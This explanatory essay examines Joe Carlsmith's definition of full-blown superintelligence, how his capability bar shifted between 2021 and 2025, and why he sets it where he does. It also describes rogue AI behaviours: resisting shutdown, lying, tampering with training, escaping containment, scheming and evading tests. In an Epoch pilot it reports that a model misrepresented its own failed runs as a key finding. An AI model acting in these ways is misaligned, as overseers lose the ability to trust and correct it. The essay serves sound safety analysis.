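# Joe Carlsmith's definition of full-blown superintelligence

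## The essay series and Carlsmith's earlier definitions

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (February 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined superintelligent AI as AI that is far better than any expert human at basically any cognitive task where such superiority is possible. The definition sets the subject of his essay series on the alignment problem, which is roughly the problem of getting the benefits of very capable AI without losing control of it. On his account, people will have solved this problem once they have built superintelligent AI agents and can safely use their main abilities. The definition covers only capability, so Carlsmith adds the word "agent" when he means an AI that also has goals and makes plans. He often writes "full-blown" superintelligence to distinguish AIs that meet this definition from ones that are closer to human level or superhuman only in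 some areas.

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. He joined Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, full-time at the start of 2019, and worked on (and later led) a team that investigated the beliefs behind its choice of causes, with a special focus on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses under study: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." His best-known work from those years, a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, is about the "bad" part. He left at the end of October 2025 for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, to help design Claude's character. Anthropic describes the values and behavior it intends for Claude in a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, which it also uses in training. In a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School, Carlsmith said he had helped write it (*Video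 and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026).

The definition predates Carlsmith's move to Anthropic by nine months, and seven of the essays came out while he was still at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith says that Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but that he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He acknowledges that informal pressure can still distort what people say. Still, in the post announcing his move, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

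### The series

The series is titled "How do we solve the alignment problem?" Its introduction and first essay appeared on 13 February 2025. The tenth essay followed on 19 March 2026, and Carlsmith's list of posts included no eleventh at the end of July 2026. Carlsmith describes the series as a high-level vision of how people might get to a solution, rather than a solution itself, and calls the vision still "disturbingly vague".

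After the definitions in the first essay, Carlsmith works out when an AI agent would have reason to seek power, and then what a civilisation needs to develop AI safely: the know-how to make each new level of capability safe, ways of measuring the danger, and the ability to slow down or stop. The fourth and fifth essays are about using AI to work on safety, including alignment research. He first discusses technical approaches in detail in the sixth, *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). That essay and the next divide the work between shaping an AI's motivations and limiting what it can do. He then considers whether motivations that are alien to us can be safe, and how to get AIs to do philosophy in ways people would endorse. The tenth essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, returns to slowing down.

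The seventh essay clearly shows why it matters in this series whether an AI is fully superintelligent or merely very good. One way to prevent trouble is to block an AI's routes to power, but a capable enough AI may find routes that humans could neither think of nor detect. Carlsmith considers blocking most promising for AIs short of superintelligence, and "extremely dicey" for full-blown superintelligences when humans have only untrusted AIs to help. A reader who took "superintelligent" to mean "better than people at several important things" would get from that essay a much gloomier view of near-term AI than Carlsmith holds.

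### The alignment problem and loss of control

Superintelligent agents could do a lot of good, such as curing diseases or speeding up science. They might also be hard to control, and the usual argument for worrying about this starts from the premise that power is useful.

Agents with very different final goals have reasons to want many of the same means, an idea known in the field as "instrumental convergence." For example, an AI agent with the long-term goal of proving as many theorems as it can would benefit from more computing power, money to buy it, and staying switched on. The same things would help an agent whose goal involved shipping containers or cancer drugs. In his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith used "power" for roughly this kind of means, defining it as whatever tends to be useful, in a given environment, to many kinds of agents with many kinds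 of aims.

On that definition, it is close to a truism that power is useful, but it takes a further argument to show that an agent would seek it. An agent could recognise that taking over a data center would serve its goal and still not try, because the attempt would probably fail or because it also cares about not breaking rules. Carlsmith seems to have come to think that his earlier treatment was too quick on this point. He presents the second essay as an improvement because in it he considers an agent's overall incentives, which depend on its options as well as its motivations.

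In the 2021 report, Carlsmith explains why he singles out power-seeking from the other ways AI can go wrong by comparing it with nuclear contamination. Contamination is hard to clean up and hard to contain, but a power-seeking agent, unlike contamination, would be trying to spread and would adapt to whatever people did to stop it. An AI that does not seek power can also cause a lot of harm, but the power it already has limits that harm, and it won't fight to keep that power when people step in.

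Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it engages in power-seeking of this problematic kind and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. Examples are resisting shut-down, lying about its own motivations or capabilities, tampering with its training, escaping from the environment where it runs, and taking resources without permission. The condition about intention excludes some alarming cases. An AI that a doomsday cult designed to destroy the world has not gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense when it tries to do so. An AI general that invades a neighboring country for a dictator who wanted the invasion has not necessarily gone rogue either, but it does if it refuses to return control of the army when the dictator asks.

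Carlsmith discusses a case in which intentions are unclear. A company writes rules for its AI that, read literally, imply the AI should lie about its safety-relevant properties when it thinks a terrorist is questioning it. The rule-writers never considered this, and Carlsmith concedes that it may be hard to say whether they intended the lie. He replies that the behavior he most wants to prevent isn't like this, because if a rulebook read literally implied killing everybody, its writers would have rejected that after a moment's thought, whether or not it had ever occurred to them. This seems right for flagrant cases. He allows that some of the unclear cases could also have high stakes, and he doesn't claim to have settled those.

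A "loss of control" happens when rogue behavior occurs on a large enough scale and nobody manages to correct it. Rogue AIs then dominate the planet, and humans are either dead or no longer have much say in what happens. Carlsmith prefers this term to the more common "AI takeover", which suggests one coordinated plot. Many AIs with different aims can go rogue separately, keep fighting and trading with one another, and still collectively end up with all the power. Humans came to dominate other species in much the same way, without any one group coordinating it.

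When people give AIs power voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, that does not count as a loss of control, though it can make one easier. For example, an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage it. The possible scenarios therefore range from an AI that has been granted very little power and breaks out of a locked-down test environment, to a world in which AIs already run the companies, courts and armies with people's consent and then stop obeying.

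None of the rogue behaviors on Carlsmith's list requires superintelligence. For example, a fairly modest agent can try to avoid being switched off. Disempowering humanity requires far more capability, at least from all the rogue AIs combined, and in 2021 Carlsmith had to decide how much more his account of the risk should assume.

### The bar in 2021: some tasks that bring power

The report estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith split the scenario into six premises: that the relevant AI becomes feasible, that there are strong incentives to build it, that building it safely is much harder than building it unsafely, that some deployed systems seek power in damaging ways, that this scales up until it disempowers more or less everyone, and that such disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.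 From these premises he estimated a probability of about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

Carlsmith defined "the relevant AI" in the first premise by three properties, one of which is "advanced capability". A system has this property if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks which, at advanced levels of performance, grant significant power in today's world. He had in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together could meet the condition if they automated the tasks almost completely.

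This is a much lower bar than the one he would set in 2025. An AI that was even slightly better than every human hacker and propagandist, but mediocre at mathematics and hopeless at writing novels, would pass. Carlsmith said explicitly that the condition did not require superintelligence, "human-level AI", or AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term he found people used in incompatible ways). He wanted to pick out systems whose power-seeking would be worth taking seriously, in aggregate, as a route to human disempowerment, and he preferred to include some that would turn out not to be very threatening rather than leave out some that would. In his terms, the threshold is closer to being necessary for danger than sufficient for it. He had yet to hear of a good threshold that was both, and doubted that there is one.

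He also admitted that the bar is imprecise. Which tasks bring power depends on the state of society and technology, so the same AI could meet the bar in one decade but not in another. As a more precise alternative, he mentioned his favorite, a level of automation at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. But he thought the danger could arise before machines reached that level.

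The other two properties concern agency. A system does "agentic planning" if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has "strategic awareness" if those models can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go, is a planner but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A thermostat does not plan at all. Writing an excellent business plan on request does not make a language model a planner unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions. Carlsmith stated explicitly that a planner's objectives did not have to be long-term.

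### The bar in 2024: vastly better across the board

In August 2024, Carlsmith posted rough notes titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, where he tried to say what would count as solving it. In the notes, superintelligence means cognitive performance vastly better than human "across the board".

The 2024 definition requires an AI to be vastly better than humans at practically all cognitive tasks, whereas the report required it only to be better at some tasks. It also drops the reference to power. In 2021 a task counted because of what it would let an AI do in the world, but now it counts simply because it is cognitive. The definitions differ largely because they serve different purposes. The report was estimating a risk, and too high a threshold would have left out dangerous systems. The 2024 definition is used to say what success would be, so if the threshold were too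 low, people could claim to have solved the problem of making AI safe when they had only handled a fairly easy case.

The requirements on agency also became stricter. The agents in the notes are still strategically aware planners, but they must now be "long-horizon" planners too. Carlsmith doesn't entirely separate agency from capability. His definition of superintelligence mentions only cognitive performance, but when he later breaks safety goals into six components, a single entry under "capability profile" describes a strategically aware, long-horizon planner with vastly superhuman general capabilities.

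Carlsmith also wrote that there are levels of intelligence beyond "vastly better than human", but that he was not talking about those or about AI as intelligent as physics allows.

The notes led first to a four-part series, *How might we solve the alignment problem?*, which Carlsmith marked in December 2025 as almost entirely superseded by the newer one. The first essay of the newer series covers some of the same ground as the opening of the notes, under the same title, and sets the capability bar in about the same place. Carlsmith's additions mostly make the definition more precise. In 2025 he compares AI with any expert, whereas in 2024 he compared it with "human" performance without specifying which humans he meant. Tasks at which nobody can be far better than an expert no longer prevent an AI from meeting the definition. The notes only set the higher levels aside, while the essay names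 the lowest level that counts, calling an AI that just barely meets the definition a "minimal superintelligence".

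## What the definition says, clause by clause

Carlsmith gives the definition in section 3 of the first essay, while explaining which benefits people might want from superintelligent AI. He first describes superintelligence as AI with "vastly-better-than-human cognitive capabilities", then more fully as AI that is "way better than any expert human at basically any cognitive task". He limits this to tasks "where such superiority is possible", and adds that the AI's capabilities don't have to be as powerful as they could be. Most of the other evidence for what he means is in footnotes and in the alternatives he contrasts with superintelligence.

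### The wording

"Vastly" and "way better" both require a large gap between the AI and humans, but Carlsmith doesn't quantify it. An AI that narrowly beat the best human at everything would not qualify, because he lists using fast AI agents that are only somewhat better than humans among the other ways to get the benefits of superintelligence. He probably has in mind a gap like the one in chess (not his example), where the best programs would beat the world champion in practically any match.

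"Any expert human" sets a separate comparison for each task. The AI has to be far better than the best mathematician at mathematics and far better than the best tax lawyer at tax law, even if no single person is good at both. It seems fairer to take "expert human" to mean the kind of expert who exists now than to include emulations of human brains. Carlsmith does class high-fidelity emulations as humans rather than AIs, because they would inherit human motivations. Applying that here would raise the bar a good deal, since the AI would have to far outperform even a very fast emulation of a great physicist. But he makes the classification for another purpose, to mark off the systems that raise the alignment problem.

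In "basically any cognitive task", "basically" allows some exceptions and "cognitive" leaves out physical skill, so an AI without a robot body can meet the definition. Because the definition covers only cognitive tasks, meeting it guarantees little about how fast the world would change. Carlsmith mentions real-world experiments and new infrastructure as bottlenecks that better thinking may not remove. If curing cancer mostly means waiting for experiments to finish, a superintelligent AI might not do it much sooner than AIs slightly better than humans, unless it found ways to learn more from less data.

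His example of a task that doesn't count is tic-tac-toe. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and an attentive adult can learn to make none, so even the most capable AI could only draw against that adult. Predicting the toss of a fair coin is another such task, since nobody can expect to be right more than half the time. Without this exception, no AI could be superintelligent, because there would always be tasks like these. "Such superiority" refers back to "way better", so the exception also covers tasks where an AI could be only a little better than the experts. Taken literally, the condition removes all these tasks from the definition, so an AI that kept losing at tic-tac-toe could still be superintelligent, though Carlsmith would presumably find such an AI strange.

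In a footnote to the second essay, Carlsmith says that the series is about solving the alignment problem for minimal superintelligences, the ones that only just meet the definition. He distinguishes them from whatever might come out of an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better AIs that build better ones still, if people pushed it as far as it would go in the near term. (A maximal superintelligence would be the most capable AI that anyone could build at the limit of science and technology.)

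Carlsmith asks whether even a minimal superintelligence could take over today's world easily and in many different ways, if it faced reasonably competent monitoring and security and had no chance to improve itself first. His best guess is that it could hack through the best present-day efforts to contain it "like butter", and that a variety of paths to takeover would then be quite plausible.

Carlsmith uses "full-blown" only to contrast superintelligence with weaker AIs or AIs with more uneven abilities, and he does not define the word separately. Even a minimal superintelligence, which is far above human level across the board, counts as full-blown.

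### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only four cognitive tasks, each scored from 0 to 100, and that "way better" means at least 30 points better. A task counts only if the highest possible score is at least 30 points above the best expert's. The AI passes such a task if it scores at least 30 points above the best expert.

| Task (all scores invented) | Best expert | Highest possible | AI | Does the task count? | Is the AI far better? |
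|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100 | 100 | 100 | No (no room above the expert) | – |
| Proofreading a page | 96 | 100 | 100 | No (4 points of room) | – |
| Proving theorems | 40 | 100 | 95 | Yes (60 points of room) | Yes (by 55) |
| Designing experiments | 50 | 100 | 75 | Yes (50 points of room) | No (by only 25) |

This AI is not superintelligent, even though it equals or beats the best expert at all four tasks. The word "basically" doesn't allow for its failure at one of the two tasks that count, though it might allow for one failure in two thousand. If the AI's score for designing experiments rose to 80, it would be a minimal superintelligence, with 20 points still to gain.

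The 30-point margin is arbitrary. The same AI qualifies if the required margin is 20, and it also qualifies if the margin is 55. Nobody could beat the expert at designing experiments by more than 50 points, so at 55 that task no longer counts, and the AI passes the only one left. A stricter reading of "way better" can therefore make the definition easier to meet, because it can shorten the list of tasks. This probably matters little in practice, because in most difficult fields there is no sign that today's experts are close to the best possible performance.

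### Capability and agency

The clauses so far concern only how well an AI performs. In the first essay, Carlsmith describes AI agents roughly as AIs that use sophisticated models of the world to make and carry out coherent plans, at least partly to achieve fairly long-term objectives in the world.

In the second essay, Carlsmith breaks this down into six conditions. Four of them concern how the AI works:

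- It can search for plans, choose between them and carry them out.
- Planning actually drives its behavior in the case at hand.
- It sticks to a plan for long enough to execute it.
- Its search includes plans that involve going rogue, which requires it to understand what power could do for it.

The other two concern motivation. The AI has to care at least a little about causing some outcome, and it has to care over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI that must finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to benefit from hacking into extra computers.

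By default, "AI agent" in the series means what Carlsmith calls the dangerous type, an AI that meets these conditions. He adds in a footnote that the agent need not actively consider rogue plans if it knows enough about its situation to be able to, and that a reasonably long time horizon means, say, more than a month. He leaves out the further condition that going rogue would be rational for the AI given all its options and motivations, so an agent in his sense could behave well indefinitely. He also thought in early 2025 that existing AI agents already met four of the six conditions, at least weakly, though none was anywhere near superintelligent.

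A system could meet the capability definition without being an agent. For example, it might answer any question, from protein chemistry to tax law, far better than any expert, but do nothing between questions. It wouldn't choose its answers for the effects they will have, and it would have no aims that outlast the conversation. Carlsmith lists non-agentic AIs among the ways to get the benefits of superintelligence without superintelligent agents, and he thinks AIs without the dangerous kind of agency could likely do a large amount of useful cognitive work. If people built only systems like this and never lost control, in his terms they would have "avoided" the alignment problem rather than solved it.

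The separation isn't complete, though. Running a company for five years is arguably a cognitive task, and an AI would have to be good at planning to do it far better than any executive. So a superintelligence must be able to plan, even if, like the language model that writes business plans on request, it doesn't use its plans to choose its own actions.

It is harder to say whether a system that never acts over long periods can be better than experts at tasks that consist of acting over long periods. It might count as better because it would excel if somebody set it up to act. Or these tasks might be among the exceptions that "basically" allows, though that seems a stretch because there are many of them and they matter. Carlsmith doesn't discuss this question.

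### Companies, uneven AIs and crowds of fast ones

Large organisations already do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner. In a footnote, Carlsmith considers whether this makes companies and countries superintelligent, and answers "kinda". Companies and countries are better than individual humans at many tasks, but not all. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. If Microsoft or Brazil had played Go against the South Korean professional Lee Sedol in 2000, well before AlphaGo, it probably wouldn't have done much better than its own best player. Choosing a move in Go mostly can't be divided into parts for different people to work on, so having more people doesn't help much.

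Companies and countries don't meet the "basically any" clause. They also aren't AI, and Carlsmith expects superintelligent AI to differ from groups of people in other ways, such as thinking much faster than a human brain and being very cheap to copy. A company that relied on both staff and AIs wouldn't be an AI agent either, because Carlsmith excludes agents made up in significant part of humans.

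An AI that is superb at most tasks and poor at a few is harder to classify. If it is poor at tasks like describing perfumes, the word "basically" in the definition presumably allows for that. If it is bad at predicting what people will do or at noticing its own mistakes, it looks more like the AIs with a "narrow/uneven capability profile" that Carlsmith lists as an alternative to superintelligence. He gives no rule for telling these cases apart. Counting the failures wouldn't be enough, since a weakness in one general skill can make an AI worse at thousands of tasks.

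Many fast AIs working together, each only somewhat better than humans, could also do far more than any expert. None of them qualifies individually, and whether the group qualifies depends partly on whether it counts as one AI. In the second essay, Carlsmith suggests that the simplest rule is to count each copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) as a separate AI, so a million copies would be a million AIs. He suspects that this rule will have some counterintuitive results, because a single conversation with Claude might involve several copies.

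He also applies his discussion to an agent built out of smaller AI parts, taken as a whole. A tightly organised group might therefore count as one agent, but it would still have to be far better than any expert at tasks that don't divide up, a requirement that Microsoft and Brazil don't meet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, treats great speed and large-scale organisation as forms of superintelligence in their own right. Carlsmith is unsure how much strategic advantage full-blown superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans.

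### What the wording leaves vague

Carlsmith doesn't specify a margin, so the worked example had to invent one. For many tasks, it isn't clear how to measure a margin. A Go program that wins 99 games out of 100 against the champion is plainly far better, but there is no such measure for history books, and good judges may disagree about whether one history is better than another.

Carlsmith also doesn't say how to count tasks. Mathematics could be one task, or each branch or theorem could be a separate task. An AI that is brilliant at algebra and ordinary at geometry fails half of its tasks if each branch counts as one, but a tiny fraction if algebra is split into many tasks and geometry is not. Someone who wanted a particular AI to pass could split the fields where it is strong into many tasks and combine the fields where it is weak into a few.

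Carlsmith seems to have the quality of the result in mind, rather than speed. He uses tic-tac-toe as an example of a task where vast superiority is impossible. If speed counted in general, this would be a bad example, because an AI could play a million perfect games while an expert played one. But speed still matters for tasks with deadlines, since a correct diagnosis is of little use after the patient has died.

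The definition doesn't mention cost. As worded, it would include an AI that needed a billion dollars' worth of electricity to outdo a novelist. But cost and speed affect whether people get the benefits. Carlsmith says that a safety measure that made an AI a thousand times slower to use would have a very serious drawback.

Finally, "any expert human" is singular, and in the footnote on companies Carlsmith compares them with individual humans, so the AI seems to be measured against one person. For some tasks this makes the bar surprisingly low. No single engineer can design a whole jet engine in a reasonable time, so an AI that only matched an ordinary engineering firm would be far better at it than any individual. The AI would need to be much more capable to be far better than the firm. The bar also depends on what tools the expert may use. A library and a computer make an expert harder to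 outperform, and if the expert may use the AI itself, it is hard to see how the AI could be far better.

### The leading models of late 2026

These uncertainties matter for an AI near the boundary. The leading models of late 2026 do not meet the definition on any reasonable reading, even though in some fields they have done things the best humans could not.

They are strongest in mathematics and parts of science, where AI has proved famous theorems that had been open for decades. OpenAI's announcement page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had already helped solve long-open mathematical problems and scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

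Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on more ordinary work done by its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee gets. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

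Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its own employees, and a score of 100% would mean the task was fine to automate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

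In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work. None met the employee standard on any task (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

"None on any task" is a narrower result than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, so the test leaves out at least some of what models can already do. It also covers only one organisation's work. But Carlsmith's bar is much higher than Epoch's. A model that can't write reports or design research to the standard expected of an employee can't be far better than every expert at those tasks, and these tasks are too common and too important to be the exceptions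 that "basically" allows. These models therefore fail on breadth, however good they are at proving theorems. The writer and business professor Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", which fits Carlsmith's description of a lopsided capability profile.

Two other Epoch tests support this, though both date from October and used slightly older models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt to get models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best result achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

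The other test used Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy video game. Mantell and Stewart report that the best model won 20% of its games at the hardest difficulty, while top human players win an estimated 85%. At the basic difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 98%, though six months earlier the leading models had struggled to win at all.

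## Why Carlsmith sets the bar at this level

Carlsmith needs to define superintelligence because his conditions for solving the alignment problem refer to it. To solve it, people have to avoid a loss of control, gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, build superintelligent AI agents, and become able to safely elicit those agents' main beneficial capabilities. Eliciting a capability means getting the performance an AI would give if it tried its best to do the task the way people want.

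The conditions are weaker than they may sound. "Access" means only that some humans could have the benefits if they chose to. People who could cure cancer with superintelligent AI but never do so still meet that condition, as does a totalitarian regime that uses the AI mostly for bad ends. "Main" means people need only roughly the same benefits, since a route that doesn't involve superintelligent agents might be slower or cost more. The conditions also don't require the AI to have particular goals. Safely getting good work out of an AI by limiting its options counts, and Carlsmith acknowledges that this departs from some standard uses of "alignment".

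### Avoiding, handling and solving

In Carlsmith's terms, people fail on the problem if they lose control, and there are three possibilities if they keep it. They *avoid* the problem if they build no superintelligent AI agents, as is the case today. They *handle* it if they build such agents but can't safely use the agents' main abilities, perhaps because they dare to use them only for mathematics. They *solve* it if they meet all the conditions.

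He also calls an outcome a "victory" if people keep control and have access to the main benefits, and a "costly non-failure" if they keep control without that access. Solving the problem guarantees a victory, but avoiding or handling it can also bring one if people get the benefits in other ways, such as from weaker AIs or emulations of human brains.

The bar for superintelligence affects which of these labels an outcome gets. The table applies three bars to three invented futures in which people keep control.

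| Invented future | Bar from the 2021 report | Carlsmith's 2025 bar | Bar at maximal superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents slightly better than the best humans at science, hacking and strategy, but mediocre elsewhere. People can safely use all their abilities. | Solved | Avoided | Avoided |
| Minimally superintelligent agents. People can safely use their main abilities. | Solved | Solved | Avoided |
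| Minimally superintelligent agents. People dare to use them only for mathematics. | Handled | Handled | Avoided |

If Carlsmith used the lowest bar, people in the first future could say they had solved the problem before they had dealt with an AI far better than they were at nearly everything. If he used the highest, people in the second future, who have safe superintelligent help, would get the same label as people today, who have none.

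"Avoided" isn't a criticism, since the first future also counts as a victory on Carlsmith's 2025 bar if its uneven agents provide roughly the benefits of superintelligence. He still concentrates on solving the problem, partly because people may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if avoiding them would have been wiser. He also expects many of the techniques to help with handling the problem, and he sees value in working on an especially hard version of it, though perhaps not the hardest.

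### Why the bar is not higher

The hardest version would require what Carlsmith calls "safety at all scales". People would have to be in a position to go on safely to maximally superintelligent agents, the most capable that anyone could ever build. He thinks this is sometimes what people mean by a "scalable" solution to alignment. His argument for aiming lower has four premises:

1. People today can't usefully think ahead to all the problems that maximal superintelligence would raise.
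2. The same safety techniques don't have to work at every level of capability.
3. AIs that are at least minimally superintelligent would be better placed than people to work out how to go further.
4. Solving the problem in his sense gives people safe access to that help.

Carlsmith uses "help" to mean that the AIs would probably do effectively all the work. They might report that they can't find a safe way to go further. He accepts this possibility because if the AIs tried their hardest and failed, humans would have failed too.

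The first premise is plausible, but it could also support a lower bar. If people can't foresee the problems of maximal superintelligence, perhaps they can't foresee those of minimal superintelligence very well either. Carlsmith acknowledges a case for not thinking ahead to superintelligence at all, and says only that he is less sure about it.

The fourth premise requires that some of the AIs, given the options they actually have, choose to help people make the next generation safe, or tell people that they can't. It also matters when the help arrives. On Carlsmith's definition, one developer could solve the problem while a rogue AI is already loose, or while less cautious rivals hold most of the power. The definition requires that nobody has lost control yet, but not that the next few decades, or even months, will be safe.

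A curator at LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI alignment, raised a related objection to Carlsmith's 2024 notes. The curator had read some way into them before realising that they weren't about AI of the greatest possible intelligence. They seemed to be about AIs that could end disease and give superb life advice, but perhaps not upload everyone into computers and redesign the human mind. The curator thought focusing on such AIs might be a good choice, but that it "rests on a bunch of empirical beliefs" about how AI will develop, which Carlsmith mostly left out of the notes.

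The 2025 essay deals with the complaint about clarity, since Carlsmith now distinguishes minimal from maximal superintelligence and says which he means. Neither he nor the curator lists the empirical beliefs, but one must be about speed. People have time to use AI's help if it stays near the minimum for years. But if something far more capable follows within weeks, they have to make it safe almost immediately, and a solution for the minimum covers only a small part of what they need. It also matters whether the leading developers could reasonably stop at the minimum while others continued.

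In his tenth essay, from March 2026, Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could use controls on computing power to prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. He is less confident about longer periods, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of performance. He cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that this requirement halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, but AIs that do AI research might speed it up. Carlsmith therefore eventually states some of the beliefs that the curator found missing, and they make his bar look reasonable if people can slow down near it.

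Another commenter on the 2024 notes doubted that people could stay in charge at any level of superintelligence. The commenter argued that even a tame superintelligence that only gave advice would really be in charge, because its advice could change the people who took it in ways they never expected. The commenter concluded that people need to make AI takeover itself safe, by giving AI the values that humanity would hold after ideal reflection.

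In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith calls a standard of this kind "complete alignment" and says he doesn't think people need it to get the main benefits. The usual argument for it assumes that nothing can contain a superintelligence's pursuit of its long-term goals, and that if those goals are even slightly wrong, the future will be nearly worthless. Carlsmith expects limits on an AI's options to help with safety, along with motives such as a strong aversion to lying. It is more plausible that these would help with a minimal superintelligence than with a maximal one, but still far from certain, since he guesses that even a minimal one could hack its way out of today's best containment.

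### The case for a lower bar

Carlsmith cares most about what he calls "transition benefits", meaning help from advanced AI in making the arrival of advanced AI go well, rather than benefits such as curing cancer. For example, AI could design safety measures for the next generation of systems, deal with the risks that incautious developers create, help governments coordinate, or help people think through difficult ethical questions about what to do next.

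AIs could provide much of this help before they become superintelligent. Carlsmith therefore grants that there is a case for focusing on safe access to the transition benefits of earlier AIs, which might be closer to human level or have more uneven abilities. He calls these AIs a key source of hope.

Carlsmith's most detailed version of this idea is the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) defines it as AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts.

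Carlsmith now thinks he was asking the wrong question when he asked how hard it would be for humans to align a superintelligence without AI help. If humans could do that, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and then use its help to align the superintelligence. But they might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't align a superintelligence without its help. Carlsmith thinks that even if both routes work, the one through the MVP is probably faster, because AIs can do research much more quickly and in much larger numbers than humans can.

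Humans who have an alignment MVP could still review its research as it comes out and intervene only when they find a problem. A reader of the essay objected that research which still requires humans isn't really automated, so it might not be as fast as the argument needs. Carlsmith replied that readers could treat an alignment MVP as AI that is ready to take over the research completely, and that this wouldn't change his analysis much.

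Carlsmith has two reasons for keeping superintelligence as the goal of the whole series, even though an alignment MVP might seem a better goal because it would be easier to build and would help so much. He thinks people may benefit from considering superintelligence's distinctive difficulties in advance. He also expects earlier AIs to raise some of these difficulties, because those AIs will probably be strongly superhuman in several important fields.

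The same reader asked him for examples of these difficulties. Carlsmith answered that, compared with AIs that merely match top human researchers, superintelligences seem:

- more likely to scheme, that is, to hide their aims while working towards power
- more able to tamper with the evidence people get from behavioral tests and from tools for looking inside an AI
- harder to control by restricting their options
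- better at finding strategies that humans haven't thought of
- harder for humans to supervise

These are all differences of degree. An AI that is superhuman only at hacking could already be hard to contain, and one that is superhuman only at persuasion could already mislead its supervisors. This supports Carlsmith's second reason, but it also means that nothing on the list begins abruptly at the level he chose. The list is a good reason to prepare for AIs well above human level, but a weaker reason to set the bar exactly where he does.

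### How an alignment MVP could mislead people

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) that the earlier milestone is more dangerous than it looks. They consider a plan, partly inspired by Carlsmith's, in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. They argue that people could end up confident that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the first generation isn't scheming and nobody is sabotaging the research.

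Much of alignment research consists of judgments that people are bad at checking. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much they can infer from that evidence about the AI they care about. Later experiments tend to expose mistakes of this kind in physics, but in alignment a mistake might come to light only after people have deployed the AI, when it could be too late.

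Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 50% chance of being a schemer and passes ten tests. An honest AI always passes, and a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in a thousand tries, so the probability that this AI is a schemer falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all the tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let any schemer pass every one. The probability that the AI is a schemer is then about 9%, roughly ninety times higher.

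Human research can have the same flaws, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when AIs do the work. Copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval also tends to leave in place the mistakes that human reviewers miss. AIs may also make mistakes that a human researcher would hardly ever make, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

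Carlsmith had already identified evaluation as a central problem. He is fairly optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and he hopes to use AIs to do a great deal of it first, including research on how to evaluate more conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues question the first step of that plan, because people may easily check an experiment but still have to judge whether it is relevant to a more capable AI. They give a good reason to doubt that people would know when they had an alignment MVP, though they don't show that one is impossible.

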